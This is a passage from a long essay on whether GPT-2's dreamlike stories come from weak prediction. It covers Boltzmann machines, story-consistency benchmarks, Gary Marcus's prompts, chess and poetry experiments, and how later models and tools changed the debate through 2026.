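The simpler of the two designs that Alexander's acquaintances mentioned is the Boltzmann machine, a set of units that switch on and off at random, with links that make some pairs likely to be on together. Training alternates between two phases:

1. **With data.** The program fixes some of the units to match a real example, lets the others settle, and records how often each linked pair is on together.
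2. **Without data.** The program releases all the units, lets the network run freely, and records the same thing.

It then changes the link between units i and j by

Δwᵢⱼ = η × (⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ with data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ running freely),

where sᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, the angle brackets mean an average, and η sets the size of the step. Pairs that go together in reality get a stronger link, and pairs that go together only in the network's fantasies get a weaker one. When the fantasies have the same statistics as the data, the two terms cancel and learning stops. Another commenter on Slate Star Codex, Daniel_Burfoot, proposed that dreams do this for the brain. Francis Crick's older theory that "we dream to forget" is similar, since it has REM sleep weaken the less relevant parts of memories.

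The wake-sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 1995, uses two sets of connections. One set works upward from data to possible causes, such as from an image to "cat", and the other works downward from causes to data. In the wake phase, the network takes a real image, infers its causes, and trains the downward connections to reproduce the image from them. In the sleep phase, it picks causes at random, generates an image from them, and trains the upward connections to recover the causes. Nobody has to label the generated images, because the causes that produced them are already known.

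Alexander's acquaintances had a real parallel, and Hobson and colleagues cite the wake-sleep algorithm themselves, but the parallel is between dreams and networks other than GPT-2. GPT-2 trains only on text from the web and never learns from text it generates, so if dreams are a step in learning, its stories are not dreams in that sense.

### Weak predictors

That leaves Alexander's suggestion that GPT-2 and the sleeping brain are both bad at prediction. Keeping characters and settings consistent may be the hardest part of prediction, and so the first to fail in a system that predicts poorly.

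Alexander's picture of a sleeping brain running at 5% capacity is wrong, at least for REM sleep. Hobson and colleagues cite scans in which several regions, including the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, are more active than in waking. The dreaming brain loses particular abilities rather than 95% of its overall capacity. The comparison with GPT-2 can still hold, because the lost abilities include those needed to keep a plot coherent.

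Weak machine predictors drift for a well-understood reason. During training, the text before each prediction was always written by a person, but when the model writes, more and more of that text is its own output. Suppose an unlucky draw produces "the Two Rings". The model must now continue a text with two Rings, and its training data is little help with that. It has learned to continue in the manner of the preceding text, so it follows confused text with more confusion. The beginning of the story was still available to GPT-2, since the whole story fits in its context window.

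Small risks of contradiction also add up over a story. If each token had an independent 1% chance of introducing a contradiction, a 500-token story would have a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of containing none. With a 0.1% chance per token, that would rise to 61% (0.999⁵⁰⁰). A tenfold improvement in the predictor would therefore make most stories consistent, where almost none were before. The risks are not really equal or independent, since many tokens, such as "the", can hardly contradict anything and one mistake may lead to another. But the calculation shows why a modest difference in skill can look like a difference in kind.

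### What happened as the models improved

If dreaminess is a symptom of weak prediction, better models should write less dreamlike stories. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a large test, in which language models were given 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, about twenty times the length of GPT-2's battle scene. Another model, o4-mini, then searched each story for contradictions and had to quote both conflicting passages.

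OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) averaged 0.71 contradictions per 10,000 words, and GPT-5 (2025) averaged 0.11. The real gap is probably larger, because GPT-4o wrote only about 1,200 words per story and GPT-5 about 9,000, and a shorter story has less to contradict. The worst of the 21 systems, a 13-billion-parameter model tuned for long texts, averaged 3.66.

The true numbers are higher, because the checker misses many errors. To test it, Li, Guo and colleagues had a model insert 1,000 errors into 200 stories, and the checker found 550 of them. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found 171. This supports Sarah Constantin's complaint that people who skim machine-written text don't notice what is wrong with it.

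The contradictions that remain are mostly about facts and details, such as a character's appearance, a name or a quantity, and more than half of GPT-5's were of this kind. Problems with time and plot come next. A changing number of Rings would be a factual contradiction, so this weakness of GPT-2's has become rarer without disappearing. But a hero whose eyes change colour after 3,000 words reads like a proofreading mistake, and a story needs many such mistakes close together to feel like a dream.

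*Lost in Stories* offers mixed evidence for the theory of drift. In two smaller models, the passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole, meaning that the models had spread their probabilities over more candidates for each token. We would expect this if contradictions often come from sampling a bad token when the model is uncertain. But the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text, and it should have grown faster if each mistake led to several more.

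Longer works give mixed evidence. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to plan and write whole books, and found that it followed the prompt and its own plan less closely in the later stages. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) had GPT-5 write single chapters of about 5,000 words, partly to avoid losing coherence in longer output.

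Machines haven't clearly caught up with human writers either. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, had models retell classic short stories in a modern setting, and ran their best plot-hole detector on both versions. It flagged the retellings more than twice as often as the originals. It flagged summaries over 50% more often than the originals, although a summary may leave out the sentence that explains an apparent hole.

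Measured error rates vary widely between studies. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.07 contradictions per 10,000 words for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) reports 6.2 for the same model, using longer stories and a revised version of the same benchmark. Both figures are far below the rate in one 430-word GPT-2 story, which has five clear contradictions, or more than 100 per 10,000 words. However, that rate comes from a single story, which people checked line by line.

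These gains may not come from better prediction alone. The newer models are larger than GPT-2, but their developers also trained them to follow instructions, and some reason at length before they write. The "continuity enforcer" may therefore explain part of the improvement, and there are experiments on this that keep the predictor the same.

In 2019 a commenter named AISec, who worked in the field, expected the next step to be a system that writes from an outline and keeps track of who is dead, alive or in pain. Wan and Chen built something very close to this. Their program first has a language model write an outline, and then has it write one chapter at a time. After each chapter the model updates a record with three parts: the current condition of every character, the past events that may matter later, and the promises the story has yet to keep, such as a planted clue. The next prompt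 contains the outline and the record but none of the earlier chapters, though the model can search them. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words in stories of about 10,000 words, this time counting every instance instead of every type:

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Whole story in one pass | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Outline and a running summary | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Outline and a structured record | 6.4 | 6.8 |
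| Knowledge graph of people and events | 16.8 | 11.4 |

The structured record cut DeepSeek's contradictions by 31% without changing any of the model's parameters. It cut Luna's by 14%, and a plain summary did slightly better. The knowledge graph made both models worse, so not every enforcer of consistency helps. *ConWriter*, which checks each scene against a record and rewrites the sentences that conflict with it, cut DeepSeek's contradiction rate from 1.07 to 0.13, but on only 20 stories.

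Weak prediction is still the best of Alexander's three explanations, since it needs no sleep phase and the stories improved as the models did. But the lack of any step that checked new sentences against earlier ones probably helped make GPT-2's story dreamlike. That is closer to Hobson and colleagues' account of the quiet frontal cortex than to their theory of free energy.

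## How far pattern completion goes toward general competence

A machine-learning researcher who had read the essay about dreams wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was still a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends up the internet and serves a slightly unappetising slurry of it on request. Alexander replied on his blog the next day that he had resisted the urge to say the same of the researcher's mother, though he thought it would have been true (SSC Podcast, 2019).

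Alexander's *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence* (2019) makes the case by describing increasingly careful plagiarists. A careless one copies out "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell". A more careful one changes "powerhouse" to "energy dynamo", and a still more careful one also rearranges the sentence. The most careful keeps only the idea, understands it well enough to put it in any words, and no longer counts as a plagiarist. On this account, GPT-2 reads a million fantasy battles, reduces them to the concept of a fantasy battle, and builds a new one from that. Alexander thinks people do the same and that "the difference is how finely we blend it".

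Alexander expects readers to object that people have original ideas. He replies that most fantasy novels copy Tolkien or *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and that Tolkien himself was blending history, literature and human experience. Scientists, in his view, find patterns in reality that nobody has seen before, and Einstein was very good at recognising them. On deep understanding, he argues that GPT-2 already has "faculties" that nobody taught it, such as counting from one to five or writing poetry, and that reason is another faculty machines can learn. He says he is "trying to play down humans", not to play up GPT-2.

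### Similar results from different methods

The plagiarists' results differ by degree, but they may not all use the same method. A thesaurus program could replace "powerhouse", and a program with a few grammar rules could reorder the sentence, without any information about cells. Someone who understands the idea can also work out what would happen to a cell if a poison stopped its mitochondria.

A pupil who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 gives the same answers as one who has learned to multiply, until the teacher asks for 13 × 17. Similarly, a battle scene in a familiar genre can't show whether GPT-2 and people share a method, because different methods could give similar results. To find out, we need problems on which different methods would give different answers.

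Alexander has a better argument, a thought experiment about P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not to find. He imagines a text predictor with near-infinite computing power and training data, including a great many proofs. The simplest model that predicts the next step of any proof would probably have the same structure as mathematics, or as the brains of mathematicians. Given the prompt "P != NP", it would continue until it had a proof. Alexander adds that it would still be a brute-force pattern matcher, and that intelligence is pattern matching at a high enough level.

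This at least gives a reason why prediction should lead to understanding, because with enough examples, a general rule is a more compact way to predict them than a list. But real models have limited data, and training may produce a cruder method. Predicting proofs also differs from predicting what people write. In 2019, every text that claimed to prove P ≠ NP was wrong, so a perfect predictor of web pages, given a heading that announced such a proof, might well produce another convincing but incorrect one.

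A sceptic who commented on *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* called the model "just a remixing engine" and said its apparent intelligence is a distorted reflection of the people who wrote its training text. Alexander could accept the description and reply that people are remixing engines too, in which case the dispute would be about what a remixing engine can do.

### Tasks that GPT-2 picked up from web pages

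Radford and colleagues gave a more precise version of the claim about untaught faculties. A system built for one task learns p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A general system has to learn p(output | input, task), because the same paragraph might need translating or summarising. Ordinary text often specifies the task. Some web pages, for example, contain a French sentence followed by "which translates as" and the English, so a model that predicts those pages well must learn to translate a little.

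They tested this "zero-shot", meaning that they gave GPT-2 a prompt but no further training:

| Task | How the prompt indicated it | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | The passage, the conversation so far, and "A:" | 55 F1 | People: 89 |
| French to English | Pairs of translated sentences | 11.5 BLEU | Best system trained without paired translations: 33.5 |
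| English to French | Pairs of translated sentences | 5 BLEU | Word-by-word substitution: slightly better |
| Summarising news | The article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | Three random sentences from the article: 21.0 |

All three measures run up to 100 and reward overlap with what people wrote. F1 combines precision P, the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, with recall R, the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave:

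F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference is "red wooden barn" and the model answers "barn", then P is 1, R is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5, or 50 on the scale in the table.

Reading comprehension is the best of these results. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers from the same test, CoQA. Some of the test's news articles were in GPT-2's training data, but this added at most about one point to its score. Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often used simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

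GPT-2's translation scores are poor, but it is surprising that it could translate at all. Radford and colleagues had tried to remove non-English pages from the training data, and found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes that remained, or one part in 4,000.

GPT-2 had learned what a summary is better than it had learned to write one. When summarizing articles, it confused details like how many cars had crashed, or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt, and copying out an article's first three sentences would have scored higher, at 31.6. But its score fell by 6.4 points when Radford and colleagues left out the cue "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read".

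These are real untaught abilities, as Alexander said, though Radford and colleagues considered them "far from use-able". Size clearly mattered. On factual questions, the smallest of their four models did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question, while GPT-2 got 5.3 times as many right. GPT-2 still answered only 4.1% correctly, but the test is hard. Alec Radford, who had thought he was good at trivia, got 14 right out of the 100 questions he tried.

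### Poetry and chess

Alexander had listed poetry among GPT-2's abilities, but when he tried the small public version, he couldn't get it to rhyme or scan. He concluded that a model that had never heard sound obviously couldn't work out rhythm from strings of letters. Then Gwern Branwen, a writer who experiments with neural networks, retrained the small model on 117 megabytes of English poetry from before 1923, and it produced passages of regular iambic pentameter. Alexander responded in *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry* (Slate Star Codex, March 2019): "I was wrong; it just didn't have enough training data."

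Written text contains a good deal of information about sound. In a line that alternates weak and strong syllables, "again" usually starts on a weak one and "mighty" on a strong one. From thousands of poems, a model can learn which words fit where, which amounts to learning the stress pattern.

When Branwen supplied lines by Alexander Pope, who rhymes in strict couplets, the model wrote one good couplet, then lost the rhyme, the metre and finally the grammar, ending in invented words like "wholubil" or repetition like "as well as well as well". A commenter named IdleKing suggested that errors were compounding, which also makes machine-written stories drift.

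Alexander also slipped nine lines of Tennyson's "Ulysses" among the samples. He admitted that if he hadn't known the source, he would have skimmed them and assumed they contained several mistakes. Readers can easily mistake human poetry for machine-written poetry, and the reverse.

In December 2019 he asked Branwen whether GPT-2 could play chess. Branwen's collaborator Shawn Presser trained a copy on written records of games, and had it playing within a week. Slate Star Codex published the game in which Alexander, who plays once every couple of years, beat it in 26 moves. GPT-2 lost its queen in the middle of the game like this:

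1. Alexander's clumsy opening happened to resemble a standard one, the Indian Game, and GPT-2 gave standard replies.
2. In that opening, Black's queen often goes to the square a5, from which it can attack the white king along a diagonal that ends at e1.
3. Alexander had castled, which took his king off e1, and on move 12 he put his own queen there.
4. On move 13 he moved a knight off the diagonal, attacking Black's queen. GPT-2 moved the queen to a5, where White's queen simply took it.

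The player ggreer, who worked this out in the comments, concluded that "pattern matching can't always substitute for knowledge". Alexander thought a program would need to be a better pattern-matcher than this to get very far. Both descriptions fit, because the move to e1 was in the text GPT-2 was continuing, but GPT-2 either had no accurate record of the board or didn't use the one it had.

Two other comments limit what the game can show about general competence. Haru pointed out that GPT-2 had in fact been trained for chess, on more games than any reader would ever see. Alexander wondered how impressed to be that "the same AI" could write poems, compose music and play chess, but Branwen and Presser had retrained it for these tasks, so its successes show the versatility of the design rather than of a single trained model. Gurkenglas observed that GPT-2 was predicting how the game would continue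 rather than trying to win, so if its opponent blundered, it might predict a game between two blunderers and play badly too.

### Marcus's prompts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thought GPT-2's failures revealed more than its successes. His January 2020 article in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, treated the model as a test of an old dispute. Empiricists, following John Locke, hold that minds learn almost everything from experience. Nativists, including Marcus, think minds start with some built-in structure, such as a grammar or a concept of physical objects. Marcus wrote that empiricism had "every advantage in the world" in this test, since GPT-2 started with hardly any built-in structure and learned from 40 gigabytes of text.

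Marcus praised GPT-2's fluency and its ability to stay on topic. It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". But given a prompt in which two trophies are put on a table and another is added, it gave the total as five. For a man from Delphi, in Greece, it gave the likely language as Greek, Latin or "Coptic Arabic" on different attempts. Its accuracy on Marcus's pilot benchmark was about 20.6%.

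He concluded that "prediction does not equal understanding". GPT-2 had predicted that a number would come next without working out what had happened to the trophies. People also understand sentences they could never have predicted, such as Shakespeare's comparison of his beloved to a summer's day.

The Shakespeare example is a good reason not to equate understanding with guessing the next word. The trophies are a weaker example, because "five" is also a bad prediction. A model that predicted such sentences well would have to count, or do something equivalent. It was unclear whether training on more text would teach a model to do that, and Marcus couldn't find out by testing a single model.

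Some of Alexander's commenters also doubted this, arguing in 2019 that scaling would not necessarily improve quality and that networks can't learn the rules of addition.

### Whether size fixed the failures

In June 2022 Alexander tried Marcus's prompts on the latest version of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which had about a hundred times as many parameters. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, published on the blog that replaced Slate Star Codex, compares the answers. Some of them were:

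| Prompt, in brief | GPT-2 | GPT-3, 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies, then another: the total is | Five | Three |
| Four plates with one cookie on each: the total is | 24 | 4 |
| I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent | Creole | Greek |
| I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent | Spanish | Spanish |
| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving | 6–8 drops of beer | A third of a litre of water |

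Alexander judged that GPT-3 correctly completed between five and seven of the nine Marcus prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He also tried similar prompts in case OpenAI had added Marcus's by hand, and found no sign of it. He scored the newer version of GPT-3 at 4.5 out of six on harder prompts that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had used against the original. One of these was about a person with a glass of cranberry juice that had a little grape juice in it. The original GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died, while the newer version wrote that the person took a sip to check the taste.

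Alexander defended the answer about Trenton, New Jersey. Americans don't tell each other that they speak fluent English, so someone from Trenton who mentions a language probably means another one. When he rephrased the prompt as a question about a person's likely first language, GPT-3 answered "English". He is right that some of the prompts tested both whether the model would treat text as a logic puzzle and whether it could solve one.

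Alexander concluded that whenever Marcus found a failure, a larger model fixed it within a year or two. He said this did not prove Marcus wrong, since these models might still lack some kind of intelligence, but that the particular failures were not evidence of it.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that any given prompt had become more likely to get a correct answer, but saw "zero qualitative change". He also relayed Davis's criticism that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older models got wrong, and so couldn't have noticed any answers that had got worse. Retesting only failures can also make a model look better than an equally good one. If two models each answer every prompt correctly half the time, the second will get about half of the first one's failures right and appear greatly improved. When Davis ran the full set of questions that he and Marcus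 had used on GPT-3, he found a much smaller gain, and some answers got worse.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could break GPT-4 within a day. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Both men thought the next model would be better and still make mistakes, so the bet would not have settled their disagreement about whether the improvements would stop short of human ability.

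Alexander argued that they might not, partly because the systems were still much smaller than a brain. GPT-2 had roughly a billion parameters and GPT-3 a hundred billion, while his admittedly "irresponsible" figure for the brain was 100 trillion. He saw no reason to conclude from the two smaller systems that a brain-sized one would fail. He also gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He thought a model of the world, in a child or a network, was the deepest layer of pattern-matching, which develops as the brain or network gains capacity. He put his confidence in this theory at close to 50–50. One child is a small sample, and similar scores don't establish a similar method, for the same reason as with the plagiarists.

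The evidence from arithmetic is mixed. Alexander noted that GPT models had learned to multiply two-digit and then three-digit numbers as they grew, so the pessimism about addition was at least premature. But a pupil who has learned to carry can handle numbers of any length, given enough paper, so a skill that improves one digit at a time looks more like an approximation of the rule. Alexander thinks his own arithmetic is like that, since he has trouble multiplying three-digit numbers in his head.

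In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had described him as claiming that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI is a dead end. Alexander's post now reads "provide evidence" instead.

### The claim in 2026

In 2019 Alexander accepted the label "pattern matcher" and applied it to people as well. In February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he argued that "next-token predictor" describes how a model was trained but little of what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about sex. Similarly, training on prediction can produce any internal process that helps to predict.

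His example comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the length of the line by a kind of rotation. So even predicting the next token can involve measuring and comparing, much as Othello-GPT's predictions involved representing a board, though we can't infer from this how much any particular model has learned.

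By late 2026, some AI systems could do far more than Marcus's prompts required. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). So a machine can help prove a famous conjecture without the near-infinite resources that Alexander imagined.

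The same month, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), which tested six recent models on tasks based on the group's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Some of this may resemble what the researcher called slurry in 2019.

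The Riemann proof is not a clean test of what Alexander claimed in 2019, because today's systems do more than predict text. Kelsey Piper makes this point in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), where she describes next-token prediction as one stage of training. Three additions matter most here:

- **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This changes the goal from writing what a person would probably write to getting the answer right. A commenter on the chess game, Tim Martin, had explained the difference in 2020: GPT-2 would always play like the people in its data, whereas a program that is trying to win, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, can keep improving.
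- **Step-by-step reasoning.** The model writes out intermediate results and builds on them. Asking for this was not enough in 2022. When Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died, and asked it to think step by step about when the cow would be alive again, it allowed nine months for the birth of a new one.
- **Tools.** A model that can run a calculator will add correctly whether or not its network has learned to carry.

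To isolate what text prediction contributes, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without these additions. Even then, people could disagree about what counts as an addition. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that deliberate reasoning emerges from scaling up quick, intuitive thinking, because the few million years between chimpanzees and humans were too short for a new kind of intelligence to evolve. In 2022, Marcus had made an exception for language models joined to symbolic systems, which work by explicit rules. A proof checker such as Lean is a symbolic system, so he could count the Riemann proof as partly a success for the approach he recommended.
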